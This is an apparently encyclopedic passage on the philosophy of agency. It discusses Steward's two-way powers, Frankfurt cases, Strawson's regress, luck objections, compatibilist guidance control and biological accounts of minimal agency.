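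### Why radium is not an agent

Radium is a hard case for an account that relies so heavily on openness, since nothing earlier seems to fix when one of its atoms will emit a particle. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Steward accepted the apparent consequence that portions of radium or their atoms might have a two-way power to emit or not emit a particle at a given time. In 2020 she withdrew this claim as a mistake.

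Her reason depends on the difference between having a power in general and having the power to use it at a particular time. At noon, a bowl of unsalted water has the power to start dissolving salt at noon. Salt dropped in then would start to dissolve because of what the water is like at that time. Radium has a general power to emit radiation, but nobody can make an atom emit a particle at noon in particular, and if it does, nothing about the atom at noon explains why it did so then. Steward concludes that the radium only takes part passively in something that happens at a random time. The fact that a thing did something at noon does not show that it had the power at noon to do it then.

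Steward still holds that radium can settle matters. Whether the atom would emit a particle at noon was open until the emission settled it, but the radium did not settle it by exercising a two-way power. Settling an open matter is therefore not enough to make something a source. The thing must also have power over the outcome at the time, and chance does not give it that. Nor would random numbers give that power to a computer program, such as a language model, which usually uses them to pick the next word.

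The revision creates a new difficulty. Steward showed that the water has a power at noon by pointing out that something could trigger the dissolving then. If some trigger would be certain to make the woman on the bench stand up at noon, her power looks one-way. If no trigger would, her power begins to resemble the radium's. Steward needs a third possibility, in which the timing depends on the woman even though no trigger guarantees it. Steward thinks that this is what acting is, and suggests that life may have brought such powers into the world. But the comparison with radium only distinguishes two-way powers from the radium's power, without explaining what a two-way power is.

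It also shows that Steward's two kinds of power do not cover every case. No conditions guarantee that radium will emit a particle at noon, yet its power is not two-way. In *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, Buckareff avoids this problem by defining one-way powers more broadly. He counts the decay of strontium-90, another radioactive substance, as the exercise of a one-way power that needs no trigger.

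### Frost's dilemma

Kim Frost doubts, more basically, whether two-way powers are possible at all. Philosophers usually tell powers apart by what they are powers to do. Frost asks whether a single description covers everything that a supposed two-way power is a power to do. If one does, the power is one-way. Somebody who can cry on any day of the week does not have a seven-way power, because she does the same thing each time. Likewise, if refraining from standing up is one kind of acting, the power to stand or refrain is just the one-way power to act. But if no single description covers both, there seem to be two one-way powers, one to stand and one to refrain. Either way, two-way powers do not distinguish free agents from everything else.

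Steward accepts that agency is a power to do only one thing, to act, but denies that this makes it one-way. She had already explained in *Responses* (2013) that not using a power is not a way of using it. A woman who has not sung for an hour had the power to sing or not sing the whole time, but did not exercise it. The "two ways" are the two possible outcomes when she has a chance to sing, singing and not singing. There are exactly two because one is the negation of the other. Steward adds that the singing has its source in the woman only because she need not have sung.

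This reply answers the dilemma as Frost states it. But it means that the woman differs from the water only in being able not to use her power when all the conditions for using it are met. Radium can also fail to emit a particle when nothing prevents it, so Steward still has to explain what makes the singing up to the woman. Steward concedes that her notion partly resembles Reid's "active power", which left the same question open.

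Frost's own solution comes from Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. Fire can only heat things, but a doctor can use the same medical knowledge to heal or to harm, because anyone who knows the steps towards health also knows the steps away from it. Medicine is properly the power to heal, but a doctor who poisons a patient still exercises that power. Frost therefore rejects the assumption that exercising a power always means doing what it is properly a power to do. This allows a single power to have two opposite exercises. Frost sees it as an advantage of Aristotle's account that neither the healing nor the harming is accidental in relation to the doctor's knowledge.

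Steward doubts that this solution works for other kinds of knowledge. Disease is the absence of health, but it is hard to say what the corresponding absence would be for knowledge of French or chemistry. The solution would also exclude animals that act without reasoning.

Another problem is what decides whether the doctor heals or harms. Aristotle says that desire or choice decides, so the doctor does whichever he decisively wants. Steward asks why the desire is not just one more condition if it and the other conditions together guarantee the result. If it is, the power is one-way again. She imagines a doctor who cannot work during attacks of acute anxiety. If being free of anxiety is a condition for using his medical knowledge, then some states of mind are conditions, and Frost has to explain why desire is not one of them.

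Steward also finds her conception in Aristotle. In one passage he says that some powers need not operate when the occasion arises, and that desire or choice determines whether they do. She takes him to be discussing the powers of animals in general. Ian Campbell disputes this in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026). He points out that the preceding lines are about rational powers, that Aristotle restricts choice to adult human beings, and that the translator added the word "animal". Campbell also rejects Frost's reading. He argues that for Aristotle, exercising medical knowledge means contemplating health or disease, and that producing either requires other powers as well.

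Frost now thinks that Aristotle's account "has little to do with freedom", according to the *Introduction* (2026) to a collection of papers on two-way powers. Steward's conception is closer to that of the medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus, who described the will as a power to act or not to act at all. But Scotus was describing how people choose, and Steward would have to show that spiders have a similar power without having a will in Scotus's sense.

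### Does "settling" have to mean what Steward means?

Clarke accepts that cows and spiders are agents, and he grants for the sake of argument that agents settle things. But he objects that people use "settle" and "up to you" to express several different ideas, only some of which conflict with determinism. In the sense Steward needs, an action settles whether something is so only if, given the laws of nature, the action guarantees the answer and nothing earlier did.

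Clarke offers an example in which settling a matter does not seem to require that earlier events left it open. He reads about the murder of President Kennedy, talks to people who know about it, and makes up his mind whether Oswald acted alone. At that moment he settles what he believes. Even if earlier events made his conclusion inevitable, he had not made up his mind until then. In that case, the past had settled the matter in one sense, and he settled it later in another. The phrase "up to you" also has more than one sense. When a professor tells a graduate student that how she arranges her studies is up to her, he may mean only that the handbook neither requires nor forbids what she has in mind.

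Steward had tried to exclude such cases by saying that nobody can settle a matter *at a particular time* if something settled it earlier. In *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee* (2014), she concedes that this does not work, because the longer phrase is ambiguous in the same way. She also concedes that she was too quick to treat all compatibilists as causal theorists. Clarke's objection does not depend on the causal theory, since even a determinist can believe that whole animals cause their bodies to move. But Steward maintains that people's actual concept of agency includes settling in her stronger sense. She regards this as an empirical question that psychologists can help answer.

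Steward draws part of her evidence from infants, who from about three months old treat some of the things around them very differently from others. She thinks this grows into a conception of an agent as something that moves its own body, has a point of view, wants things and tries to get them, and settles what its body will do. She also points out that people easily understand weakness of will, as when someone has excellent reasons for getting out of bed and firmly intends to do it, but still doesn't get up. She also cites work by the philosopher Shaun Nichols suggesting that people think agents can do a thing or not, whereas inanimate things have to do what they do. She has reservations about this work, partly because Nichols assumes that agents cause their actions. Like Alvarez and Hyman, she thinks that actions are causings and that agents do not cause their actions.

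This evidence does not show that people think of actions as undetermined. A baby can expect a dog to move by itself without having any view about whether the past fixed its movements. The person who stays in bed may have been too tired to get up. Buckareff grants that people making decisions think they have a two-way power to choose between their options, but he doubts that this is true of agency in general. Steward's remarks about physics also count against her view. If she would respond to a proof of determinism by giving up the link between agency and openness, rather than by concluding that nobody has ever acted, the link seems less central to the concept than she claims.

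Even a concept that everyone shares may not fit the world. Steward thinks we should presume that this one does. She argues that it probably evolved because it was useful, and that the simplest explanation of its usefulness is that animals work differently from inanimate things. But the concept could be useful even if determinism were true. Nobody watching a cat can work out everything that affects its next move, so it would still help to think of the cat as able to do more than one thing.

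### Reasons and souls

Buckareff accepts that people may need the *concept* of a two-way power to think about their decisions, but he denies that anyone needs to believe in two-way powers that do not reduce to other powers. He argues, among other things, that such powers leave us without an adequate account of how people act for reasons. The woman's dislike of getting wet explains why it made sense for her to stand up. But if she could have had exactly the same dislike and stayed on the bench, it does not seem to explain why she stood up instead.

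Steward comes closest to answering this in her replies to Frost. She denies that wanting to do something is in general a separate state that must be present before the action. When someone stands up, and nothing suggests accident or duress, we conclude that she must have wanted to. On this view, desire is not one more condition that makes the action inevitable. But this does not answer Buckareff, because a desire that we attribute to the woman only because she stood up cannot explain why she stood up.

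Christian August Crusius, an eighteenth-century German philosopher, offers a more promising reply. According to the *Introduction*, Sonja Schierbaum takes him to hold that reasons are necessary but not sufficient for a choice. On this view, the woman's reason partly explains why she stood up, because she would not have done so without one. The rest of the explanation is that she actively embraced one option. If a critic asks why she embraced that option, the source theorist can only repeat that she did.

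Buckareff also objects that irreducible two-way powers imply substance dualism, the view that minds are things of a different kind from bodies. He points out that most defenders of these powers regard them as strongly emergent, meaning that they go beyond any powers an animal gets from its more basic properties. One might naturally suspect that a power so independent of the body must belong to something else.

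Steward considered a similar worry in 2012 and answered, "My agents are animals". She means living things made of physical stuff, and she doubts that the idea of any other kind of agent makes sense. This shows that she does not believe in souls, but it does not show that a physical animal could have the power she describes. For that, a whole animal must also be able to affect its parts in a way that does not reduce to the parts' effects on one another. Buckareff proposes that two-way powers are "derivative", meaning that an organised creature has them only because of more basic powers. People could then still speak of two-way powers, but these would not let a creature do anything beyond what its more basic powers allow.

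Some philosophers who accept two-way powers and reject determinism doubt that these are powers to cause anything. Thomas Pink argues that a cause either determines its effect or leaves it undetermined, whereas a free agent determines what happens even though nothing guaranteed that she would. Vanessa Carr thinks that nothing could determine an outcome in that way. On her view, when a woman raises her arm, her action determines that the arm rises because the rising is part of the action, or identical to it, and not because it is an effect. If Carr is right, the woman can be the source of the movement without causing it, and agency is not a special case of the causing that water does.

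### Could Gunnar have done otherwise?

Many philosophers believe that someone can be responsible for an action without having been able to do anything else. Their main evidence is a kind of story that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In one version that Steward discusses, Gunnar plans to shoot Ridley. A neurosurgeon called Cosser also wants Ridley dead, so he puts a device in Gunnar's brain. If Gunnar shows any sign of wavering, Cosser will use it to give him an irresistible desire to shoot. Gunnar shoots Ridley without wavering, so Cosser never uses the device. Gunnar seems just as responsible as he would have been without the device, yet he could not have avoided shooting Ridley.

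Such stories have led some incompatibilists to stop requiring "leeway", the ability to do otherwise. They require only that the agent be the source of the action, meaning that no deterministic process starting from causes beyond the agent's control produced it. Steward objects in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power* (2022) that leeway is "part and parcel" of being the source of an action. If Gunnar is the source of the shot, he exercised a two-way power in firing it, so he could have left that power unused.

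Steward explains how this can be true despite the device by distinguishing two senses of "shoot". A man who drops a loaded gun may shoot somebody without performing any action of shooting. Similarly, a doctor and a drug can both cure malaria, but only the doctor's power to cure is two-way. If Cosser had used the device, Gunnar would have shot Ridley in the same sense as the man who dropped the gun shot somebody, and Cosser would have settled that it happened. So although Gunnar could not have avoided shooting Ridley, he could have avoided performing the *action* of shooting him.

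John Martin Fischer, who accepts Frankfurt's conclusion about responsibility, could reply that the device works by giving Gunnar a desire, so Gunnar would still be acting. Steward answers that this takes the causal theory of action for granted. But her answer is hard to reconcile with what she says about parents whose children are trapped in a burning house. They may be unable to stop themselves from running in, yet she agrees that they act, because they can still choose the front door or the back. If the device only gave Gunnar an equally strong desire and left him to choose how to stand and aim, he would seem to be acting too. For Gunnar not to be acting, Cosser would have to control those details as well, and Steward presumes that he would. She could also fall back on her weaker requirement, since Gunnar, who shoots without interference, could at least have shot Ridley slightly differently.

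Fischer and Pereboom think alternatives this slight are irrelevant. An addict who cannot help injecting heroin is no more to blame because he could have used his other arm. Steward agrees that the choice of arm has nothing to do with blame, but she thinks it matters because, if earlier events had fixed every detail of the movement, the addict would have contributed nothing and there would have been no action. This repeats the settling argument, so anyone who sides with Clarke about settling can hold that the addict is the source of the movement even if his past made every detail of it inevitable.

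Steward requires much less of a source than Kane does. She accepts that people get their principles and habits from their upbringing and their society, and she does not think they must have made themselves to be the sources of their actions. In Steward's view, Kane's official need not have formed the character that made her refuse the bribe. It is enough that the official could have pushed the envelope back across the desk a moment later or with the other hand.

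## Can anything with parts and a past be an ultimate source?

On Kane's view, the official must have helped make the character from which she refuses the bribe. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody can do this in the way that true responsibility requires, whether or not determinism is true. If he is right, there may be no ultimate sources, at least of the kind Kane wants. Other critics ask how a thing that persists through time can explain why an event happens when it does, whether an action that nothing determined is more than luck, and what a whole person could add to what her neurons do. Compatibilists ask why a source should need any openness at all.

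### The regress

Applied to the official, Strawson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. She refuses the bribe because of how she is, mentally speaking. She has certain values and preferences, for example.
2. So to be truly responsible for refusing, she must be truly responsible for being that way, at least in some respects.
3. To be responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and her choice must have worked.
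4. She could make such a choice only in the light of values she already had.
5. So she must be responsible for those values too, which means that she chose them in the light of still earlier values, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

The argument is consistent with people changing themselves. Perhaps the official spent years learning to resist temptation. But whether she tried, and how well she succeeded, depended on what she was already like, and her first attempt at self-improvement came from her heredity and upbringing. Chance may also have played a part, but she is no more responsible for chance than for her genes. This is why Strawson is unconvinced by Kane's self-forming actions. He asks why the official isn't merely lucky if her struggle with herself turns out well when nothing guaranteed that it would.

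He also considers the idea that she has a self independent of her character, which considers her desires and then decides what to do. But unless chance is involved again, this self must decide as it does because of the way it is, so one can ask whether it is responsible for being that way.

A source theorist can reply that a source need not have made itself. A fire can start in a barn that did not build itself. Strawson is discussing an extreme kind of responsibility, which he explains through heaven and hell. If people have it, it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal punishment could be just. Steward's cat can begin to stalk a mouse without being responsible in that sense. Even as a claim about responsibility, the demand for self-creation has doubtful support. Robert Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues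 that some commonsense ideas support it and others contradict it. For instance, people blame a cruel man for his cruelty without first finding out whether he chose to be cruel.

The first step of the argument is also open to dispute. In one version, Strawson writes that what you intentionally do "flows necessarily from how you are", and he calls this step incontrovertible. Anyone who believes in two-way powers denies it, since on that view the official could have taken the bribe while being exactly as she was. Strawson would answer that whatever does not flow from how she is must be chance. So the regress argument works against an agent with a two-way power only if the objection from luck works too. On its own, the regress argument rules out only a being that is responsible for everything about itself, which is far more than an ultimate source has to be.

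### Why now?

Baron-Schmitt answered Broad's argument about timing by pointing out that the water pulls on the ions at noon. This answer doesn't work for Chisholm's agent, who causes an event in his brain without doing anything further, and who was there a minute earlier, perhaps with the same beliefs and desires. McKay (2022), in *Is Agent Causation Possible?*, quotes Carl Ginet on this problem. Ginet argues that only some difference between the agent at one time and the agent at another could explain why the event happened just then, and that the agent as such is the same at both times.

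Suppose the woman on the bench sits through ten minutes of drizzle and stands up at noon. Randolph Clarke has raised objections of this kind against agent causation, but he also worked out a reply for its defenders. On what he calls an integrated account, the woman and her reasons cause her action together, as a spark and oxygen together cause a fire. Her reasons cause it without making it inevitable, and a law of nature ensures that she causes it when and only when they do. Her reasons arise at particular times, so they can help explain when she acts. Perhaps she stands up around noon because she felt the first drops run down her neck shortly before.

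Michael McKenna and Derk Pereboom find it suspicious that the agent's tendencies always match the strength of her reasons, because nothing about the agent as a substance explains the match. McKay agrees, adding that it would be just as odd if fuel, heat and oxygen always occurred together. The integrated account also explains less about timing than it seems to. If the woman's reasons left it open whether she would stand at noon, they can explain why she was likely to stand at about that time, but not why she stood at noon rather than half a minute later.

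O'Connor denies that anyone owes an explanation of that, because one can explain why something happened without explaining why it happened rather than something else, or why it happened then rather than at another time. A lump of radium explains why a Geiger counter clicked, though nothing explains why it clicked exactly at noon. Anyone who thinks that causes don't always determine their effects has to accept explanations like this, and Ginet himself believes that free actions have no determining cause. McKay thinks O'Connor wins this exchange. But the reply is uncomfortable for O'Connor, because it relies on a similarity between agents and radium.

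McKay's own objection is about explanation and does not depend on timing. He assumes that a cause must at least partly explain its effect, and that a thing's having a property counts as an event. If the woman causes her standing independently of every event that involves her, then she must explain it independently of all her properties. That leaves only the fact that she exists, which does not explain why she stood up. A possible answer from Clarke is that mentioning the agent tells us *how* the action came about, even if not why. McKay replies that this only repeats the claim that she caused it.

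This is a good objection to the idea of a bare substance that acts independently of its properties, but few source theorists need that idea. Water dissolves salt because of the charges on its molecules, and it is still the water that dissolves the salt. Likewise, the woman can stand up because of her properties, including her dislike of rain and her power to stand up or stay seated. This doesn't explain why she stood up at that exact moment. A source theorist who thinks the timing was open will have to say that at some point she simply stood up.

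### Two treasurers

If nothing earlier fixes what a person decides, two club treasurers could live in separate worlds that match in every detail until noon, when one decides to steal the money in the cash box and the other decides to leave it alone. Until then, they would have the same character, the same debts and the same thoughts about the money.

The two treasurers were exactly alike until noon, so nothing about either of them before then explains why only one became a thief. According to the objection, the difference is therefore just luck, and nobody is responsible for a difference that is just luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives a version of this argument about someone who decides to steal. Dwayne Moore, in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, puts it more briefly, saying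 that if an agent's states do not determine whether an action occurs, then whether it occurs is beyond the agent's control.

Ginet turns the argument against those who think that earlier events cause free actions without guaranteeing them, and concludes that free actions need no causes at all. This doesn't seem to help with the treasurers, since there would still be no earlier reason why they differ. To explain what makes an uncaused decision something a person does, Ginet appeals to the treasurer's feeling that he is directly making it happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone could produce an event with this feeling by stimulating the treasurer's brain, and the treasurer would hardly have done anything.

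Believers in agent causation say the treasurers do differ, because at noon one caused a decision to steal and the other caused a decision not to. Critics then ask what explains that difference. Buckareff reports in *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?* that O'Connor treats an agent's power as a propensity. At any moment, each decision the agent could cause has a definite probability, greater than zero and less than one, which rises and falls with the agent's reasons. If the probability of stealing is 0.3, we should expect about three hundred of a thousand treasurers with the same past to steal. Someone who saw only the numbers could not distinguish these treasurers from a thousand atoms that each had a 0.3 probability of decaying.

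Still, the objection has a gap. Because earlier states left the decision open, nothing before noon controlled it. It does not follow that the treasurer lacked control at noon, which is when source theorists think people exercise it. To close the gap, a critic would need to show that control must always come from earlier states, which source theorists deny. But source theorists owe some account of control at noon that a radium atom does not satisfy. Steward's contrast between the radium and the woman on the bench identifies which of them has control but does little to explain what control is.

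Alfred Mele, who rejects the conclusion of the luck argument, has also described a view that places the openness earlier, in the agent's deliberation. Suppose it is open which of the treasurer's beliefs come to mind while he deliberates, so that he may or may not remember that the money is for a children's outing. The beliefs that come to mind lead him to a judgement about what is best, and that judgement may then determine his decision. He loses hardly any control, because even in a deterministic world he would not have controlled whether that thought occurred to him. Yet he has what Mele calls ultimate control, because his decision has no sufficient cause, at any earlier time, that lies entirely outside him.

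On this view, one treasurer is honest and the other a thief because only the first happened to think of the children. That seems a poor explanation of what makes the theft the thief's own. The view also fits poorly with the usual reasons for thinking that freedom requires openness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it allows a decision to be free even though earlier events determine it and the agent contributed to none of those events by acting freely. Most incompatibilists would say that such a decision was not up to the agent.

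Critics also say that the openness adds nothing worth wanting to the control an agent could have in a deterministic world. The encyclopedia describes Elena, who sees fairly strong reasons for doing one thing and weaker reasons for doing another. If her decision is open until she makes it, she may choose the option she has weaker reasons for, even though none of her reasons change. Source theorists answer that without the openness, the decision would only have passed through her from the past. But that is a claim about what a source is, and it does not show that the openness would help Elena decide better.

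### What is left for the whole to do?

If someone traced the woman's standing up back through her body, they would find muscle cells and the neurons that signal to them. This suggests another argument against her:

1. What the cells in her body do is enough to make her body rise from the bench.
2. If one thing is enough to cause an effect, nothing distinct from it also causes that effect, except where two causes each do the whole job, as when two snipers' bullets hit at once.
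3. She and her cells are not like two snipers.
4. So if she is distinct from her cells, the cells raise her body and she does not.

The second step is close to Jaegwon Kim's principle of causal exclusion. Buckareff uses a version of the principle against O'Connor, with the agent's powers in place of the cells. He argues that an agent can cause an intention only because she has the relevant powers, and only when they operate alongside her reasons. He concludes that the powers cause the intention and the agent as a substance does not. Defenders of agents reply that the things that have powers act, not the powers themselves. Buckareff responds, following C. B. Martin, that an object brings about a particular effect through some of its properties and not others, so those properties must produce the effect. This shows that an agent needs powers to do anything, but it leaves open whether powers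 could do anything without an agent. Buckareff himself admits that these properties would not exist without an agent to have them.

Cells are harder to dismiss because they are things in their own right. Steward replies that causation can also run downward, from a whole to its parts. On her view, the way an animal is organised constrains what its parts do, so the animal is more than the place where its neurons act on one another. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry illustrated downward causation with a wheel rolling down a hill. Each molecule in the rim moves in a series of arches because it is part of something round and rigid, not because of anything in its own nature.

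When the woman stands up, a great many muscle cells in her legs and back shorten in an order that keeps her from toppling over. One could explain each contraction by the signal that reached the cell without explaining why the contractions are coordinated. They are coordinated because the cells belong to an animal that is getting to its feet. The animal's organisation is therefore a real part of the explanation.

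But the exclusion worry comes back. The wheel's roundness consists in how its molecules are arranged, and each molecule moves as it does because of gravity and the pushes and pulls of its neighbours. Someone who knew all the molecules' positions and the forces on them could work out the arches without mentioning a wheel. Similarly, the organisation of the woman's nervous system consists largely in which neurons connect with which. If each neuron responds only to what reaches it, the organisation does not seem to be a further cause of what the neurons do.

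How much this matters depends on what we claim the whole does. If we claim only that the woman raised her body, we have a good reason to reject the second step of the argument. The same reasoning would show that water never dissolves salt, because its molecules do, and that the molecules don't either, because their particles do. Alvarez and Hyman have already given the alternative, on which a person and the events in her nervous system do not compete as causes.

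Steward needs more than this. If earlier events fixed what the cells did, and what the cells did fixed whether the woman rose, then she had no power to stay where she was. So Steward has to deny that the cells and the laws governing them settle by themselves whether she rises. Suppose those laws give a certain neuron a fifty per cent chance of firing. If the woman's contribution never changes how often neurons like it fire, singly or together, it is unclear what she contributes. If it does change this, then neurons in animals that are acting must behave in ways that nobody could predict from the neurons' local circumstances. That may be true, but it is a claim about brains, and the philosophical argument for it depends on already believing that animals act and that acting requires openness.

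Gasser argues that critics explain nothing by transferring the agent's role to mechanisms inside her. They still have to say why one mechanism starts an action while another produces only a reflex, such as a knee jerk. If they answer that actions have a special kind of cause among earlier events, they have divided causes into two sorts, much as believers in agent causation did. This is a fair complaint about theories that mention a mechanism without describing it, but it would not apply to a theory that explained what the special mechanism was like and why it mattered.

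### Sources in a deterministic world

Compatibilists think that something can be the source of its actions even if the past fixed them, which would ease several of these difficulties. A treasurer who steals after thinking it over differs from a kleptomaniac, and from someone who takes the money because a hypnotist told him to. These differences lie in how the theft comes about, and they would still exist if determinism were true. If being the source of a theft means being like the treasurer, then the past need not leave a source's actions open. Even a believer in agent causation can accept this. Baron-Schmitt notes that Markosian's agent-causal theory of free action is compatibilist.

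John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a detailed account of the right kind of origin in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that people can be responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" of it, meaning that the action comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds moderately well to reasons. By a "mechanism" they mean the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge.

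To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we imagine cases in which it operates under the same laws of nature but the reasons are different. Suppose there had been a camera above the cash box, or suppose the treasurer had known that the money was to pay for somebody's operation. There are two things to ask about such cases:

- Would he have recognised good reasons to leave the money alone, in a pattern that other people could understand? A treasurer who counted one witness as a reason to stop, but not two, would fail here. Some of the reasons he recognises must also be moral ones.
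- Is there at least one case in which he would have left the money alone because of such a reason?

Fischer and Ravizza set a much higher standard for recognizing reasons than for acting on them, since people often see what they ought to do and don't do it. They think a mechanism that can react to one good reason to do otherwise can react to any. This claim is contentious. A man who would stop stealing only if somebody threatened to burn down his house is not obviously able to stop for the reason that stealing is wrong.

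None of this requires that the treasurer could have left the money alone if everything before noon had been the same. In the imagined cases he has different reasons, so the past is different too, and determinism allows that he would have acted differently. The account was also designed to fit cases like Gunnar's. We set aside Cosser's device and ask how Gunnar's own deliberation would have responded to other reasons. We may find that he had guidance control even though he could not have avoided shooting.

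Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which depends on the agent's past. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. A child learns that his choices affect the world and that other people may fairly resent or thank him for some of what he does. He must base this view of himself on evidence. This process does not require him to have chosen his own values, so the regress does not start. A mechanism that somebody secretly planted in him last night would not be his own, though philosophers dispute whether this condition deals with every kind of manipulation.

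The account gives up the idea that the agent is an ultimate source. If determinism is true, events before the treasurer's birth, together with the laws of nature, fully explain the theft. Incompatibilists often rely on a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states roughly as follows: if it is not up to someone whether a certain event occurs, and not up to him whether he acts in a certain way if it does, then it is not up to him whether he acts in that way. The treasurer had no say over what happened before he was born or over the laws of nature, so on this principle the theft was never up to him.

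A compatibilist must either reject the principle or say, as Clarke argued against Steward, that the theft was "up to" the thief in another sense. Strawson thinks no such sense would justify punishment in the way people ordinarily suppose. He adds that many compatibilists readily admit this, because they think the responsibility he has in mind could not apply to anything real.

Fischer and Ravizza's proposal also needs altering if it is to be an account of agency rather than responsibility. Cats do not recognise moral reasons or see themselves as fair targets of resentment, and the proposal was never meant to cover them. There is also no general rule for deciding when two processes count as the same mechanism, so whether a tired treasurer could have resisted may depend on whether we compare him with other tired treasurers or with rested ones. Hornsby would surely add that a mechanism which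 responds to reasons is still just another item inside the person, so the compatibilist had better say that *the treasurer* responds to reasons by means of the mechanism.

### A strict version and a moderate one

On the strict view of agents as sources, a thing is the source of its action only if, at the time, it could have acted or not acted with everything earlier held fixed, and the thing as a whole settled which it did. Steward holds a view of this kind, which requires that earlier events, including events in the brain, left open whether the thing would act, and that mere chance did not settle it. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, or how an animal does it.

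It is also hard to find out whether anything meets this standard. Strawson maintains that determinism is unfalsifiable and that we have no more reason to think it false than true. If responsibility depends on its being false, he says, we can never know whether anyone is responsible for anything. By the same reasoning, we could never know whether anything is an agent in the strict version's sense. Steward would answer that we know people and cats act, and can infer the openness from this. A compatibilist about agency can be just as sure that cats act without drawing that conclusion.

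The moderate version drops the requirement of openness, so a thing need not be the ultimate source of what it does. It is still the source of an action if the action comes from its own way of taking in its situation and adjusting to it, so that it would have acted differently if the considerations that matter to it had been different. The whole still plays a part, because it is the woman who notices the rain and stands up, even though every step takes place in her cells. But the whole need not add anything to what the cells and their arrangement already do. Christian List's view fits neither version exactly, since he holds that an agent's choices can be open even if physics is deterministic.

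A striking clock fails the moderate test because it strikes twelve whether or not anyone needs to know the time. Radium fails too, because an atom's decay does not adjust to anything. A thermostat is a less clear case, since it turns on the heating when the room gets cold and would not have done so if the room had been warm. Someone who holds the moderate version and wants to exclude the thermostat must say what it takes for a consideration to matter *to* a thing, and how varied the thing's responses have to be. Appealing to openness would not help, because a thermostat with a randomly faulty switch would be no more of an agent.

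People who hold the two versions can agree about every movement anyone has seen a cat make. On the strict version, a cat that creeps round the left side of the flowerpot is the source of that movement only if it could have gone right with the mouse, the light and its own brain exactly as they were. On the moderate version, it is enough that the cat would have gone right if the mouse had.

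## Does being a source require being alive?

A thermostat passes the moderate test unless we can say what it would take for the temperature to matter *to* it. Several philosophers and biologists answer that things matter to an organism because its survival depends on them. Food matters to a cat because the cat will die without it, whereas a freezing room doesn't destroy a thermostat. They think this dependence also explains how a cat's activity can begin with the cat, without giving the cat an unexplained power to start things. Some also conclude that machines are not agents.

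### Working to stay in existence

Ordered things, such as houses, tend to decay unless somebody maintains them. A living body stays highly ordered by taking in food, using the energy to repair and replace its parts, and giving off heat and waste. Physicists call such a system "far from equilibrium", equilibrium being the run-down state it reaches after death. Steward (2020), in *Substances, Agents and Processes*, reports a comparison by the philosophers of biology Daniel Nicholson and John Dupré. A car without fuel can't move but remains an intact car, whereas an animal without food gradually loses the organization that makes it an animal.

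A living animal is therefore active before anything outside it prompts a particular action. A sleeping dog is breathing, pumping blood and replacing cells, and a noise that wakes it changes this ongoing activity. Steward thinks attention to this difference has helped philosophers understand how an animal itself, rather than events inside it, could bring about a movement.

The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates how little energy a trigger may contribute. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule, yet it might set millions of people travelling to another country, and pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. The people supply the energy themselves, and they go for reasons. A spark also carries far less energy than the gunpowder it sets off, so a weak trigger doesn't show that the thing it sets off is an agent.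 Unlike people, gunpowder doesn't use its energy to keep itself in existence.

An animal's need for food gives it something to do, but also makes it depend on its surroundings. This dependence is why Aristotle denied that animals strictly originate their movements.

Nicholson and Dupré think organisms are so unlike cars that we should regard them as processes, not things. They argue that an organism constantly replaces its matter, that a tadpole may have no interesting property in common with the frog it becomes, and that many organisms depend so closely on others that it is unclear where one ends and the next begins. Steward worries that this view would make agents disappear again, this time into processes.

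Steward replies that a substance in Aristotle's sense can change all its matter. The tadpole and the frog are one animal because they are physically continuous and the changes between them follow a pattern typical of frogs. Suppose that two tadpoles are joined, and one grows into a frog while the other remains attached to it as a lifeless remnant. The frog is physically continuous with both, but only one of them went through the changes that turn a tadpole into a frog. Nicholson and Dupré also need some such continuity if a frog's life is to count as a single process. As for boundaries, Steward admits that it is unclear whether her gut bacteria are parts of her, but denies that a believer in substances has to settle the matter.

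These replies show that organisms can be things despite the facts of biology. It is less clear that processes cannot be sources. Steward holds that agency requires a whole animal to direct changes in its own parts, and she finds it hard to see how a set of processes could have experiences. Someone who accepts the process view can answer that the whole process directs its parts. The most detailed biological definition of agency discussed below treats an agent as a network of processes.

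### Three conditions for minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start from an ordinary description of an agent as a system that does something by itself according to a goal or norm. They derive three conditions from it:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them together.
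- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of its dealings with its environment, and doesn't merely undergo them.
- Normativity: those dealings can succeed or fail by a norm that comes from the system itself. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity, but an animal can fail to find food.

An agent must meet all three conditions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual, and the warmth satisfies a norm set by its body, which must stay within a certain temperature range. But the mother is the source of the warming, so the kitten is not acting. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they aren't governed by any norm of hers, so they are not actions.

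Interactional asymmetry is the condition closest to the idea of a source, and the hardest to define. It can't be defined as supplying the energy for one's actions, because a gliding bird acts while the wind carries it, steering with slight movements of its wings. Statistical measures of influence are not much better, because a woman diving off a cliff and a woman falling off it move in much the same way after the first instant.

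Barandiaran and colleagues settle on the idea that an agent modulates its interaction with the environment, and they express it in three equations, slightly simplified here:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, because the change in each state depends on both states. Both changes also depend on background conditions, such as whether there is rock under the diver's feet. The third equation describes a change in one of these conditions, p, that depends on the system's own state over a period of time. The diver's leg muscles carry her off the rock, and she then interacts with air and gravity instead of solid ground. The environment can also change such conditions, for example when the rock gives way, but an agent changes them systematically and repeatedly.

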